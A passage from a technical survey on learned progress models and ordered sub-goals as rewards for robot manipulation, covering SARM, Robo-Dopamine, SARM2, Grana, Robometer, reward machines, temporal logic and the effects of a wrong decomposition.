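Discarding the slow recordings needs no progress model, and it worked about as well as weighting with ReWiND when the shirt started flattened. It didn't help when the shirt started crumpled, where the robot also has to judge when the shirt is flat enough to fold. The strongest evidence for SARM is its 8 successes with a crumpled shirt, compared with none for either kind of plain cloning. Its lead of 10 to 6 over ReWiND with a flattened shirt could easily be chance, with only 12 trials each.

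The weighting may also remove useful examples of how to correct mistakes. If a person undoes a crooked fold, the score should fall, so those actions get a weight of 0 and the policy learns nothing from them.

### Progress as a potential function

In weighted cloning, the progress model only scores existing recordings. Reinforcement learning is a harder test of the model because training pushes the policy towards whatever earns a high score.

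*Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a progress model on about 3,400 hours of video of robots, simulations and people. Annotators marked the frames that separate the steps of each task. The method then takes the same number of frames from every step and spaces their progress labels evenly from 0 to 1 across the whole task, so each step counts equally, however long it takes.

The model estimates the change between two frames as a *hop*, which measures progress relative to the work remaining and setbacks relative to the work already done:

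- For progress, hop = (Φ(after) − Φ(before)) / (1 − Φ(before)).
- For a setback, hop = (Φ(after) − Φ(before)) / Φ(before).

Going from 0.6 to 0.8 is a hop of 0.5, because it covers half of the remaining distance. Going back from 0.8 to 0.6 is a hop of −0.25, because it loses a quarter of the progress made. A chain of hops can never take the score outside the range from 0 to 1. From 0.8, a predicted plain gain of 0.3 would give an impossible score of 1.1, while even an exaggerated hop of 0.9 gives only 0.98.

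Errors can still build up along the chain, so the system averages this estimate with two others. One compares the current images directly with the start, and the other compares them directly with images of the finished task.

Tan and colleagues use the result as the potential Φ in the shaping reward of Ng and colleagues, which they add to a final reward. A simpler choice would be to reward the robot only for the gain in score, Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Suppose the robot has reached a score of 0.9 and has one attempt at a difficult insertion. Success raises the score to 1, and failure lowers it to 0.3. Ignoring discounting, the reward is 0.1 for success and −0.6 for failure, so trying is worthwhile only if the robot succeeds more than six times in seven. With potential-based shaping and a separate final reward, trying is better than stopping at 0.9 if the robot has any chance of success.

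The same progress model also determines the final reward. The program gives a reward of 1 as soon as the model's score reaches 0.95, so nobody has to watch the robot. But as with the CoastRunners score, potential-based shaping can't correct a mistake in this reward. If a plug that is only resting on the socket scores 0.95, leaving it there counts as success. In a test on 180 real rollouts, the model correctly distinguished successes, partial successes and failures 92.8% of the time with several cameras and 83.9% with one.

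### What the Robo-Dopamine results show

On eight real tasks, the full system averaged a success rate of 95.2%, compared with 68.0% for reinforcement learning with only a final reward and 9.8% for cloning 50 demonstrations. It needed one demonstration per task to adapt the progress model. The final-reward baseline was a separate published method, ConRFT, so the reward may not be the only difference between it and the full system.

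According to the abstract, the policy reaches 95% success within about 150 rollouts, or an hour of robot time. But in the results table, that number is the rollouts needed to reach 80% of the final success rate, which would be about 76% success. The baseline needed 183 rollouts to reach 80% of its own final rate, which was lower.

In simulation, the final success rates were almost the same (81.0% and 79.9%), but the full system needed 395 rollouts instead of 560. Potential-based shaping is meant to speed up learning in this way without changing the optimal policy.

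Tan and colleagues also removed parts of the system and tested it on three of the real tasks.

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full system | 85.0% |
| Only the chain of hops | 70.0% |
| Only the comparison with the start | 65.7% |
| No adaptation to the new task | 63.2% |
| Only the comparison with the goal | 62.5% |
| No potential-based shaping | 41.3% |

Without potential-based shaping, the policy learned to reach states that were nearly good enough and stay there. This is good practical evidence that the form of an intermediate reward can matter as much as the accuracy of the model behind it. None of these versions replaced the automatic final reward with a person's judgement, so the table doesn't show how much errors in that reward hurt performance.

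### Stages that carry over to new tasks

SARM's stage network can only choose among the stages on its list, so a new task requires a new list, new annotations and more training. In *SARM2*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this by using 21 actions that recur in many tasks, such as picking, placing, folding and pressing. These actions accounted for more than 90% of the time in 200 hours of recordings from 100 tasks. One network is trained to recognise the current action, and its output helps select which parts of a second network, called experts, estimate progress.

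An action is less informative than a sub-goal because the same action can occur at different points in a task. When a robot clears a table, for example, it repeats the same action to pick up the first plate and the fifth. The second network has to distinguish these points using the first frame of the recording and a few frames from the last several seconds.

SARM2 also drops SARM's main improvement to the labels. Its target is the negative of the remaining time as a share of the total, −(T − t)/T, which equals t/T − 1. The flattened shirt in the earlier example would get −0.8 in one recording and −0.2 in the other. Chen and colleagues say they chose this target because it was easier to adapt to rollouts of varying length.

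Knowing the current action still helps. On unseen demonstrations of ten tasks, SARM2's mean squared error was 0.020, compared with 0.034 for a version without the action network and 0.036 for ReWiND. (The abstract claims an 80% reduction over the strongest baselines, but these overall figures give 44%.)

People labelled about 100 rollouts from an early policy to adapt the progress model. The robot then practised, the model scored its rollouts, and the policy trained on the scores. Three rounds of this raised success at folding shorts from 7 to 12 out of 12 when the shorts started flat, and from 4 to 8 when they started crumpled. Three rounds with only a final reward, recorded by a person, left success at 7 for flat shorts and lowered it from 4 to 2 for crumpled ones. The progress model needed no further labelling, but a person still had to reset the scene between rollouts.

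Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Grana*, describe the stages in words instead. The user gives the system an ordered list such as "place the wing, insert the screw, tighten the screw". A vision-language model picks the first unfinished item and then estimates how much of that item is complete. With k finished stages out of K, and a share p of the current one complete, the score is

(k + p)/K

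A new task needs a new list but no new parts in the network. Training first on 200 mostly short tasks reduced the error on two long assembly tasks by 16% to 28%.

Cao and colleagues also measured how much dividing the estimate into two steps helps. On a model aeroplane with nine stages, the two-step estimate had 17% less error than a direct estimate of overall progress with 15 labelled recordings, and 13% less with 100. The effect was larger for GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model with no training on the task. Its typical error on a toy car with ten stages fell from 1.6 stages to 0.5. But GPT-6 Astra costs about $38 per recording, which is far too expensive for scoring thousands of rollouts.

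### Learning from failures without scores

Large robot datasets contain many failed attempts, and elapsed time is a bad progress label for those. People also struggle to say whether a frame from a failed attempt deserves a progress score of 0.3 or 0.4, but they can easily say that the whole attempt was worse than a successful one.

Liang and colleagues build Robometer around this idea. The network receives an instruction and two videos, and learns to predict which video follows the instruction better. The pairs come from three sources:

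- a successful and a less successful attempt at the same task
- videos of two different tasks, only one of which matches the instruction
- part of an expert video and a rewound version of it

The same network also learns to estimate progress in individual videos, using elapsed time as the label for expert recordings. The comparisons are meant to make these estimates more consistent across good and bad attempts. Both videos in a comparison have the same number of frames, so the network can't use length as a clue.

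Robometer needs no list of stages and no additional human labelling. But each comparison it learns from applies to a whole clip, so it doesn't show when a failed attempt went wrong. In a test of folding shorts, a version of Robometer adapted to the task led to 10 successes when the shorts started flat and 5 when they started crumpled, compared with 12 and 8 for SARM2. SARM2's developers ran the test and adapted only a small part of Robometer's network. Liang and colleagues, who developed Robometer, report success rates 2.4 to 4.5 times those of the best alternative in several applications.

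### Labels for setbacks and recovery

Grana's annotators label setbacks directly. They mark where each stage ends, as in SARM, and whether it succeeded. They also mark stretches where the robot works badly, for example by holding a screw at the wrong angle, and stretches where it loses progress, for example by dropping the screw. Fixed rules turn these marks into a score for every frame. Within an attempt, normal work raises the score 20 times as fast as poor work. A loss of progress resets the current stage to zero but doesn't affect finished stages.

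In one recording of the aeroplane task, the robot has finished six of nine stages and is inserting a screw. The rules give the following labels:

| Time in this stage | What happens | Share of stage complete | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The robot starts on the screw | 0 | 0.67 |
| 8.3 s | It is about to lose the screw | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 8.3 to 27.3 s | It has lost the screw and fetches a drill | 0 | 0.67 |
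| 37.2 s | It has inserted the screw | 1 | 0.78 |

During the 19 seconds without the screw, the robot carries the drill to the empty hole and back, which looks like purposeful work. SARM's formula would put the stage at 73% complete by the end of this episode, because 27.3 of the 37.2 seconds have passed. (SARM's annotators might have excluded the recording as a serious mistake, in which case the model would have learned nothing from it.)

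The rules also reduce the error in the score when the network picks the wrong stage. Suppose the screw is half inserted, so the correct score is 6.5/9 = 0.72, but the network picks the next stage, tightening. Because the network is trained to rate a stage that has not started as 0% complete, the score should be 7/9 = 0.78. If it carried over the 50% from the insertion stage, the score would be 7.5/9 = 0.83.

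This labelling takes about 1.5 minutes per minute of video, compared with 1.1 for marking only stage boundaries and 2.6 for entering progress scores directly. Fifteen four-minute recordings therefore take about an hour and a half to label.

To test the new labels separately from the network, Cao and colleagues retrained Robometer with them. They then checked how often a frame of good work scored higher than a frame of bad work from the same stage in another recording. On the aeroplane task, this happened 84% of the time with the new labels and 64% with Robometer's original ones. On the toy car, it happened 87% and 76% of the time, respectively. The labels were the only intended difference in both comparisons, though each test used only 12 frames of bad work.

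Grana also had the lowest error on all five long tasks in the study, ahead of SARM, SARM2 and Robometer, with 15 labelled recordings per task. The error is the distance from curves generated by Grana's own rules, so models that follow those rules more closely get a lower error.

The effect on policies is less clear. A policy trained on demonstrations weighted by Grana's scores assembled the aeroplane and the car in 7 of 12 trials each, compared with 5 of 12 each for unweighted cloning. In a second round, the weighted policy succeeded in 9 trials against 6 for the aeroplane, and 8 against 5 for the car. Weighting did better in all four comparisons, but by only two or three trials.

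### What a person still decides

All five systems learn to estimate progress from images, but people still define much of what progress means.

| System | Where stages come from | Credit for each stage | Training examples of setbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARM | A list for each task, marked by annotators | Its average share of the time | Rewound video |
| Robo-Dopamine | Frames marked by annotators | Equal | Pairs of expert frames in reverse order |
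| SARM2 | 21 shared actions | None, as labels follow elapsed time | Rewound video and about 100 labelled rollouts |
| Grana | A list from the user, marked by annotators | Equal | Setbacks marked by annotators |
| Robometer | No stages | None, as labels follow elapsed time | Failed attempts and rewound video |

Zhang and colleagues describe the trade-off behind these choices. People can judge things that elapsed time doesn't show, such as whether a grip is stable, but their labels are expensive and subjective. Marking a few frames and filling in the rest automatically is cheaper, although spot checks may miss an error that affects every recording. Simulator labels are consistent but cover only what the simulator tracks. Labels from a language model reproduce its mistakes.

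Standard tests can fail to detect a poorly chosen measure of progress. One common test shuffles the frames of a successful video and checks whether the model's scores put them back in order. Robo-Dopamine does very well on this test, but so would a model that had learned only elapsed time. As Zhang and colleagues note, this kind of test measures whether scores follow chronological order, and it can't show whether a score of 0.6 means that 60% of the work is done.

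Designers also set thresholds by hand, such as the 0.95 that counts as success in Robo-Dopamine and the factor of 20 between normal and poor work in Grana. The choice of stages and their order probably has the widest effect. SARM's annotators discarded recordings without the full sequence, so its training data leave out people who found a way to skip a step. Grana's score measures progress through the user's list in order. If the list puts the left wing before the right, a robot that attaches the right wing first gets no credit for it until the left one is on, even if the finished aeroplane is the same.

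## When a task has ordered sub-goals and when it does not

SARM, Grana and the classifier of Paul and colleagues all treat a task as a list of stages that every expert works through in the same order. This assumption combines several claims, and a task can satisfy some but not others.

A robot arm has to build a tower on a marked square, with a red block at the bottom, a blue one in the middle and a green one on top. The blocks start side by side, and the arm carries one at a time. The sub-goals are a correct tower of one block and a correct tower of two. Every successful attempt reaches both, in that order, and the arm never has to remove a correctly placed block. A photograph also shows how far the arm has got. For each task in the table, one of these claims is false.

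| Claim | Task that breaks it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Useful sub-goals exist | Keep a bicycle upright for a minute | After 30 seconds the bicycle is in the same position as at the start |
| Every success passes through them | Carry a cup to a kitchen with two doors | The robot can use either door |
| They come in one order | Put five items on a table | Any order works |
| Reaching one never requires undoing another | Solve a Rubik's Cube | Placing the remaining pieces means moving some that are already in place |
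| The current observation shows which are done | Add salt to soup | The soup looks the same before and after |

The drawer task contradicts two of the claims. Closing the drawer undoes the sub-goal of having it open, and a closed drawer looks the same from the front whether or not the object is inside. Zhang and colleagues describe progress in general as a hidden property of the task that depends on its history.

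The claim that a task has sub-goals is hard to refute completely. Korf (1985), in *Macro-Operators*, points out that any solvable puzzle has sub-goals of the form "get one move closer to the goal", which a program could reach one after another without undoing any. But the program would need an exhaustive search to recognise them. A sub-goal helps a learner only if detecting it is simpler than solving the task.

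### Serialisable sub-goals

Korf calls a set of sub-goals *serialisable* if there is an order in which a solver, having satisfied one sub-goal, never needs to violate it to satisfy the rest. (Later papers usually credit the idea to an article he published in 1987.)

His main example of a task without this property is Rubik's Cube. The natural sub-goals are to put each piece in its correct place, but all the published solutions he knew of temporarily moved pieces that were already in place.

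This makes the number of correct pieces a poor measure of progress. Korf tested the measure on the 2 × 2 × 2 version of the cube, whose 3,674,160 arrangements are few enough for a program to compute each one's distance from the solution. The average distance is 8.76 moves and the maximum is 11. Among arrangements with the same number of correct pieces, the average distance was nearly always within 10% of 8.76. Three other measures did no better, including one that added up the moves each piece would need on its own. The arrangements that scored closest to a solved cube were further from the solution than average. An intermediate reward based on any of these measures would therefore give a learner almost no information about how close it is to the solution.

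Korf solved this by having a program learn *macro-operators*, fixed sequences of moves that may disturb correct pieces but restore them by the end and put one more in place. If each sequence counts as a single action, the sub-goals become serialisable. A designer could then reward the learner at the end of each sequence, but a reward at every move would penalise the disturbance in the middle.

### The Sussman anomaly

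The best-known example of conflicting sub-goals involves three blocks. Lecture notes from the University of Illinois credit it to Gerald Sussman (1975). Blocks A and B start on the table, with C on top of A. The robot can move one block at a time and must build a tower with A on B and B on C.

The shortest solution takes three moves: C to the table, B onto C, A onto B. A designer might reward "B on C", since a tower goes up from the bottom, but the robot can earn this reward in one move by putting B on C while C is still on A. A is then at the bottom, so the robot has to put B back on the table, move C to the table, put B on C again and put A on B, for a total of five moves. Starting with "A on B" also leads to five moves, because the robot has to take A off again before it can lift B.

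With discounting, the detour can even be the best policy. Suppose γ = 0.9, the robot gets a single reward of 1 the first time B is on C, and completing the tower earns a final reward R. The detour is worth 1 + 0.66R and the direct route 0.9 + 0.81R, so the detour is better if R is below about 0.65. Above that, the direct route is better, but an untrained robot will probably find the one-move reward long before it completes a tower.

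Whether these sub-goals are serialisable depends on how one reads Korf's definition. If it requires only that a suitable route exists, they are serialisable, because the three-move solution reaches "B on C" and then "A on B" without undoing anything. But if it has to hold however the robot reaches "B on C", they are not, because a robot that takes the one-move route must then undo "B on C" to reach "A on B". Korf cites Sussman's work on stacking blocks as research on non-serialisable sub-goals, which fits the stricter reading. The stricter reading is also more relevant to learning from rewards, since a learner rewarded for a sub-goal will tend to find the quickest way to reach it.

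The conflict comes from the choice of sub-goals. Korf notes that it disappears if the designer adds a sub-goal of having the bottom block, C, on the table. The robot then moves C to the table, B onto C and A onto B, and the quickest way to reach each sub-goal is also part of the quickest solution.

*What Planning Problems Can A Relational Neural Network Solve?* (2023) calls a sequence of conditions with this stronger property *optimally serialisable*. From a given state, every optimal plan for the first few conditions must extend to an optimal plan that also includes the next one. "B on C, then A on B" is not optimally serialisable from Sussman's starting position, but it is when all three blocks start on the table. A designer who tests a reward only from that easier position would miss the problem.

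### Where an order comes from

Research on automated planning distinguishes several reasons for putting one condition before another. Koehler and Hoffmann (2000), in *On Reasonable and Forced Goal Orderings*, define two of them, and Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia (2011), in *Ordered Landmarks in Planning*, add another:

- In a *necessary* order, one condition must hold immediately before another can become true. The drawer must be open before the object can go in.
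- In a *forced* order, achieving the wrong condition first makes the other impossible. If a robot welds a box shut before filling it, it can never fill it.
- In a *reasonable* order, achieving the wrong condition first means undoing it later. If the robot closes the empty drawer first, it has to open it again.

A learner cannot break a necessary order of sub-goals, so a program that enforces it rules out no solutions. A learner can break a reasonable order but wastes time by doing so, while breaking a forced order makes the attempt fail. If an order in the demonstrations is none of these, it may be only the demonstrator's habit.

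Hoffmann and colleagues call a condition a *landmark* if it is true at some point in every solution, which makes precise the idea of a sub-goal that every success passes through. In their example, block D is on C, and the goal is to have C on A and B on D. Putting B on D first achieves one goal but makes C harder to reach. "Nothing is on C" is a landmark, even though it is not part of the goal. Their program finds this landmark and orders it before "B on D", which avoids this problem.

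Finding all landmarks and orders exactly is as hard as planning in the worst case, so the program uses approximations. It also assumes that the solver needs to achieve each landmark only once and should do so as early as possible. This assumption fails for the drawer, which starts closed and has to be closed again at the end.

Unlike these planning methods, a demonstration does not come with a list of actions and their effects. It can show that an expert did one thing before another, but not what would have happened in the reverse order, which is how the three kinds of order differ.

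*General Policies, Subgoal Structure, and Planning Width (2023)* says that researchers have mostly not treated sub-goal structure formally, although it is critical in both planning and reinforcement learning. The paper defines a serialisation as a relation between states that specifies which ones count as an advance on the current one. Among reachable states, a series of advances must never lead back to where it began. The paper rates a serialisation by how hard it is to get from one advance to the next, and treats the difficulty as infinite if an advance can lead to a dead end. A sub-goal reward for closing the box would fail this test if the robot could weld the box shut while it was empty.

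### Tasks with several valid orders

If a robot can place five items on a table in any order, there are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible orders, and a demonstration shows one of them. If a mat has to go down first, 120 of the 720 possible orders of the six objects are valid.

A *partial order* represents this by listing only the pairs of steps in which one has to come first. For the table with the mat, the list has five pairs, one for each item that goes on the mat. *Regression Planning Networks* (2019) represents such dependencies as arrows between sub-goals and uses a neural network to predict them. Two sub-goals with no arrow between them are independent. Sub-goals that the robot has to complete together, such as having the pan on the stove and having it hot, form a block with arrows in both directions.

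Demonstrations can rule out a required order between two steps by showing them in the opposite order. The five independent items form ten pairs. If one person places the items from left to right and another from right to left, every pair appears in both orders, so two recordings are enough to rule out a required order for all ten. If people place the items in random order, it usually takes more recordings. The chance that a given pair comes in the same order in all n recordings is 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, so after five recordings an average of 10/16, or about 0.6, pairs still appear to have a required order. After eight, the average is about 0.08.

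Demonstrators are unlikely to choose the order of sub-goals at random, though. Asking them to vary it is probably a much easier solution than collecting more recordings.

Segmentation methods that enforce a single order have trouble with such variety. Take the relabelling procedure of Paul and colleagues and two demonstrations, aabbcc and aaccbb, where the expert can do b and c in either order. With three sub-goals, equal division gives:

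| State | Sub-goal 1 | Sub-goal 2 | Sub-goal 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| c | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The classifier learns that b and c each have a 50% chance of belonging to sub-goal 2 and a 50% chance of belonging to sub-goal 3. When the program then relabels the demonstrations, each of the four b's and c's in a recording has a misfit of 1 with either label, so the total is 4 wherever the program puts the boundary. The data therefore don't favor either order of b and c, and the result depends on how the program breaks ties or on small random variations in the network's training.

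The reward still has to assign a number to both b and c. Suppose a has a potential of 0, b happens to get 1 and c gets 2, with γ = 0.99. A learner that follows one expert's order, from a to c to b, earns 1.98 on the first move and loses 1.01 on the second.

Asking for two sub-goals solves the problem here. Equal division splits the recordings into aab/bcc and aac/cbb, so b and c each have a 75% chance of belonging to sub-goal 2. Relabelling then produces aa/bbcc and aa/ccbb, and the next round changes nothing. The procedure has put b and c in one group, where their order doesn't matter.

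This is what Paul and colleagues mean when they call their ordering assumption soft. But the user chooses the number of sub-goals, and if that number is too high, the program will separate sub-goals that aren't really distinct. The paper's three main experiments are a weak test of this, because they all involve travelling along a route to a goal, where the order of places is usually clear.

### Reward machines

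A *reward machine* is a small diagram of the task that a program follows while the learner acts. It has a few states, the events that lead from one to another, and a reward for each transition. The table shows one for the drawer task.

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: drawer closed, object outside | Drawer opens | 1 | 0 |
| 1: drawer open, object outside | Drawer closes | 0 | 0 |
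| 1: drawer open, object outside | Object goes in | 2 | 0 |
| 2: drawer open, object inside | Object comes out | 1 | 0 |
| 2: drawer open, object inside | Drawer closes | 3: finished | 1 |

The policy receives the state machine's current state number along with the camera image, so it can distinguish a closed drawer at the start (state 0) from a closed drawer at the end (state 3). The state machine also makes it possible to check whether the object is in the closed drawer, because the camera only needs to capture the object going in while the drawer is open.

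The designer can add intermediate rewards by giving each machine state a potential, for example 0, 1 and 2 for the unfinished states and 0 for the finished state. The shaping theorem of Ng and colleagues applies because the machine state is part of the state that the learner observes. Closing the empty drawer lowers the potential from 1 to 0, so the learner loses the credit for opening it. Okudo and Yamada's sub-goal count would have stayed at 1.

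A program that knows the machine can also learn more from each attempt. If the robot practises closing an empty drawer, the program can calculate the reward for the same movement in machine state 2 and train on that as well. This works only to the extent that the movement would have been the same with an object inside.

A reward machine can represent several valid orders by having several paths. For five independent items, it needs a state for every set of items that might already be on the table, or 2⁵ = 32 states, compared with 6 for a single fixed order. All 120 orders are paths through these 32 states. Ten items require 1,024 states, so drawing the machine by hand soon becomes impractical.

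The machine depends on reliable detection of events. Suppose the object bounces out of the drawer and the camera doesn't detect it. The machine stays in state 2, and the robot gets the final reward for closing an empty drawer. A progress model that reassesses the whole scene at every step might recover from such an error, but the machine can't unless the designer adds a way to do so.

### Temporal-logic specifications

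*Temporal logic* offers a shorter way to write down the same requirements. It extends ordinary logic with terms such as "eventually", "always" and "until". The drawer task needs two statements:

- The object is not in the drawer until the drawer is open.
- Eventually, the object is in the drawer and the drawer is closed.

The specification needs one statement for each of the five items, such as "eventually the plate is on the table and always stays there". Without the second half, a robot could put the plate down, take it away and still satisfy the statement. The specification doesn't set an order, so all 120 orders satisfy it. If the mat has to come first, the designer adds "the plate is not on the table until the mat is" and four similar statements.

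A program can translate such a specification into a machine like the one above and use it to assign rewards. Each added item lengthens the specification by only a line or two, but it may double the size of the machine.

### Learning the structure from demonstrations

In *HIRL*, Krishnan and colleagues added yes-or-no entries to the state. These entries work like a simple reward machine with one fixed order, which their program learned from demonstrations.

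Learning a machine or specification that allows several orders is harder because too many candidates fit the successful demonstrations. A specification that accepts any sequence fits them all, and so does one that accepts only the exact sequences the experts happened to use. The program needs a criterion for choosing something between these extremes.

A program can use probability to infer from demonstrations whether sub-goals have a required order. Suppose a task has five items, and the program considers it equally likely that they have a required order, which could be any of the 120 possible orders, or that any order will do and the experts choose one at random. The first demonstration has a probability of 1/120 under both hypotheses, so it doesn't help determine whether order matters. If a second demonstration has the same order, its probability is 1 under the first hypothesis and 1/120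 under the second, so a required order is now 120 times as likely as no required order. If the second demonstration has a different order, the program can rule out a required order.

The weak point is the assumption that experts choose at random among valid orders. If the same person placed items from left to right in two recordings, the program would infer an ordering rule that the task doesn't have. Recordings of two people with different habits would provide much better evidence of whether the order matters.

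Failed attempts with a known final reward also help by revealing structure that successful attempts leave out, as with the bottlenecks of McGovern and Barto. If two rollouts end with the same view of a closed drawer and only one earned the final reward, the reward must depend on something the final image doesn't show. The program can then infer that it needs at least one more machine state.

### When good stages make a poor whole

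A learner that does each stage as well as possible may still do badly on the whole task, even if the sub-goals and their order are right. Thomas Dietterich called a policy made up of stages *recursively optimal* if it does each stage in the best way for that stage alone, given how it carries out any smaller stages within it. He called it *hierarchically optimal* if no other policy that follows the same decomposition does better on the whole task.

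The Sussman anomaly, in which block C starts on top of A, shows how recursively and hierarchically optimal policies differ. With the stages "get B onto C" and then "get A onto B", the recursively optimal policy completes the first stage in one move but needs four more for the second. The hierarchically optimal policy moves C off A before putting B on C, so it takes two moves for the first stage but only one for the second.

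The same thing happens on robots when the end of one stage affects the start of the next. Popov and colleagues trained an arm that learned to grasp a brick in a way that earned the grasping reward but made stacking impossible. Training a separate policy for each stage, as *GORDON* does, carries this risk. Its motion planner can move the arm to a good starting position, but cannot undo every other effect of the previous stage.

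However, recursively optimal policies can be easier to reuse. A policy for opening a drawer that doesn't depend on what comes next can be useful in many tasks, while a hierarchically optimal one may have to open the drawer differently for a large object and a small one.

Koehler and Hoffmann found a similar inefficiency in a planning problem about changing tyres. The planner has to jack up each wheel hub to mount the wheel and put on the nuts, then lower it to tighten them. Their program correctly ordered "all wheels on" before "all nuts tight". But in the first stage, the planner lowered the hub immediately after mounting a wheel, so it had to jack up most of the hubs again in the second stage to put on the nuts. This added two unnecessary actions for every wheel except the last.

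The extra work was worthwhile, because the planner could not handle more than three tyres without dividing the problem into sub-goals. When it took the sub-goals one at a time, it solved a ten-tyre problem in about 17 seconds, including preparation. The plan had 136 actions, of which probably about 20 were unnecessary.

Some decompositions exclude the best solution. Suppose the robot has two hands and must fetch a plate and a cup from a cupboard across the room. If the policy for the plate stage can only handle the plate, the robot has to make a second trip for the cup. The hierarchically optimal policy therefore makes two trips, although the best unrestricted policy would make one.

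Potential-based shaping avoids these losses in principle, as long as one policy learns the whole task and the sub-goals only determine the potential. In the Sussman anomaly, a potential for "B on C" would still lead an untrained robot to take the one-move route, but the robot would lose the credit for that move when it took B off C again.

### How well a single order works in practice

Many physical tasks have a fixed order, at least for their main steps. A robot cannot tighten a screw that it has not inserted. Engineers also tend to build machines in which one part controls another without the second controlling the first. Brafman and Domshlak (2011), in *Structure and Complexity in Planning with Unary Operators*, discuss this one-way dependence in the control system of NASA's Deep Space One spacecraft. In a simplified engine of the same kind, a valve responds to its driver only if a safety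 unit allows it, and the driver responds to two switches. When every action is also reversible, a program can quickly find a workable order by following these dependencies.

An imposed order can work even when other orders are valid. If the five items on the table can be placed in any order, the order in one demonstration works as well as any other, and a robot that always follows it will succeed. The order becomes a problem when an item is missing or blocked, or when the robot has already placed the items in another order and receives no reward for it.

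Evidence from planning suggests that even approximate orders of sub-goals can save a lot of search. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their approximate orders with three planners on eight kinds of problem. Two versions of the FF planner became consistently faster, sometimes dramatically, and the LPG planner became faster on about half the problems. The plans were usually slightly longer.

Even a correct order does not guarantee these gains. In the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, Koehler and Hoffmann's program correctly identified that the largest disc has to reach its final position first. With seven discs, dividing the task this way increased their own planner's time from 69 seconds to 2,340 for the same plan, and they could not explain why. The same division cut a different planner's time for three discs from 8 seconds to 0.25. Brafman and Domshlak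 prove that finding an order can be hard even when one is known to exist, and that solving the task can remain hard once the order is known. In one of their examples, every action is reversible and the dependencies run one way, yet the shortest solution is exponentially long.

For the table with a mat, a designer can keep most of the benefit of ordered sub-goals without ruling out any valid solution. The potential can be 0 until the mat is down, and 1 plus the number of items on it after that. The robot then gets credit for laying the mat first, where the order matters, and equal credit for each of the other five items, which it can place in any of 120 orders.

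## What happens when the inferred decomposition is wrong

The designer of the table task knows that the mat comes first and that the other items can follow in any order. A program that infers stages from demonstrations has to work this out, and it can get it wrong. These are the main errors, with an example of each:

- A missed prerequisite: the progress score rises when the robot closes an empty drawer.
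- A false order: the score rises only if the plate goes on the table before the cup, although either can go first.
- A habit taken for a sub-goal: every expert raised the gripper high above the cabinet before closing the drawer, and the score counts this as a step.
- A misread stage: the robot gets into a situation that no recording contains, and the score is far too high.
- An unnoticed loss: the object falls out of the drawer, and the score keeps rising.

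The damage depends on whether the designer uses the score as the robot's only reward, as a potential that supplements a correct final reward, or as a weight for each recorded action in behaviour cloning.

| Error | Score is the only reward | Score is a potential, with a correct final reward | Score weights cloned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed prerequisite | Takes the shortcut and keeps the high score | Tries the shortcut first and has to unlearn it | Copies the shortcut if the recordings contain it |
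| False order | Learns one order and may get stuck if it is blocked | Gets credit late for other orders, but can still learn them | Gives good recordings in other orders too little weight |
| Habit taken for a sub-goal | Performs the habit and may stop there | May perform the habit at first, then drops it if it wastes time | Copies the habit, as plain cloning would |
| Misread stage | Seeks out the states with inflated scores | Wastes attempts on those states | Is affected only if the recordings contain such states |
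| Unnoticed loss | Has no reason to avoid or repair the loss | Has to learn from the final reward that the loss matters | Copies the actions that caused the loss |

The first use is the most dangerous because the error becomes the objective, and more training makes the robot better at pursuing it. When the decomposition is used as a potential, the shaping theorem guarantees that the best policy stays the same as long as the final reward is correct, but the robot may take much longer to find that policy. Robo-Dopamine takes its final reward from its own progress model, so a single error in that model can corrupt both the potential and the final reward. Cloning limits the damage to behaviour that somebody recorded.

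### Lingering at a high score

Using the score as the only reward can go wrong even if the score is accurate. Suppose γ = 0.99, the robot receives its current score at every step, and a rollout ends when the robot finishes the task or after 500 steps. A robot that holds a score of 0.8 for all 500 steps gets a return of

0.8 × (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰) / (1 − 0.99) = 79.5

A robot that finishes in 100 steps earns nothing after that. Even with a score of 1 at every step, it would get only

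(1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) / (1 − 0.99) = 63.4

More realistically, its score would rise evenly from 0 to 1, for a return of 26.8. Holding any score above 0.27 for 500 steps gives a higher return, so the best policy is to make some progress and then wait.

When the score is used as a potential, a robot waiting at 0.8 loses 0.8 − 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.008 per step. If the potential is zero at the start and after the end, the discounted shaping rewards add up to zero whether the robot finishes or waits. A final reward of 1 then makes finishing the better choice, since it is worth 0.99⁹⁹ = 0.37 to a robot that finishes on the hundredth step and nothing to one that waits. In weighted cloning, a pause gets a low weight because it doesn't increase the score. The policy also cannot discover that waiting earns reward, because it doesn't learn by trial and error.

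*RoboLongR* uses the settings in this example, with the score as the only reward and no bonus for finishing. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this can favour long, unfinished rollouts with high scores. Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) also use the score as the only reward in *SOLE-R1*, and report that it worked well enough without potential-based shaping. Lingering is probably less of a problem there, because their robot gets no signal that it has succeeded. If a rollout continues to its time limit, a robot that finishes early keeps earning the highest score.

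Another option is to reward only increases in the score, so that the robot gets no reward for waiting. But this does not correct a wrong score. If closing an empty drawer raises the score to 0.9, the robot can still get 90% of the available reward without touching the object.

### Missed prerequisites

Successful demonstrations rarely show a familiar action without its prerequisite, so a progress model trained on them is unlikely to learn that a closed empty drawer is a failure. Chen and colleagues create the missing examples by cutting each demonstration into segments and swapping two neighbouring ones, so that opening, placing and closing becomes opening, closing and placing. The progress labels stay the same up to the swap and are zero from then on.

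A network might learn to spot the cuts instead of the wrong order. To discourage this, the researchers also replace a stage in some demonstrations with the same stage from another successful demonstration, and leave the labels unchanged. These videos also contain cuts, but their stages are in the right order.

Recognising that a closed drawer is empty requires memory, because the evidence is no longer visible. The network processes up to 100 frames at once and carries forward a summary of earlier ones. Training has two rounds. The first uses segments of equal length, and the second cuts each demonstration where the slope of the first-round score changes sharply.

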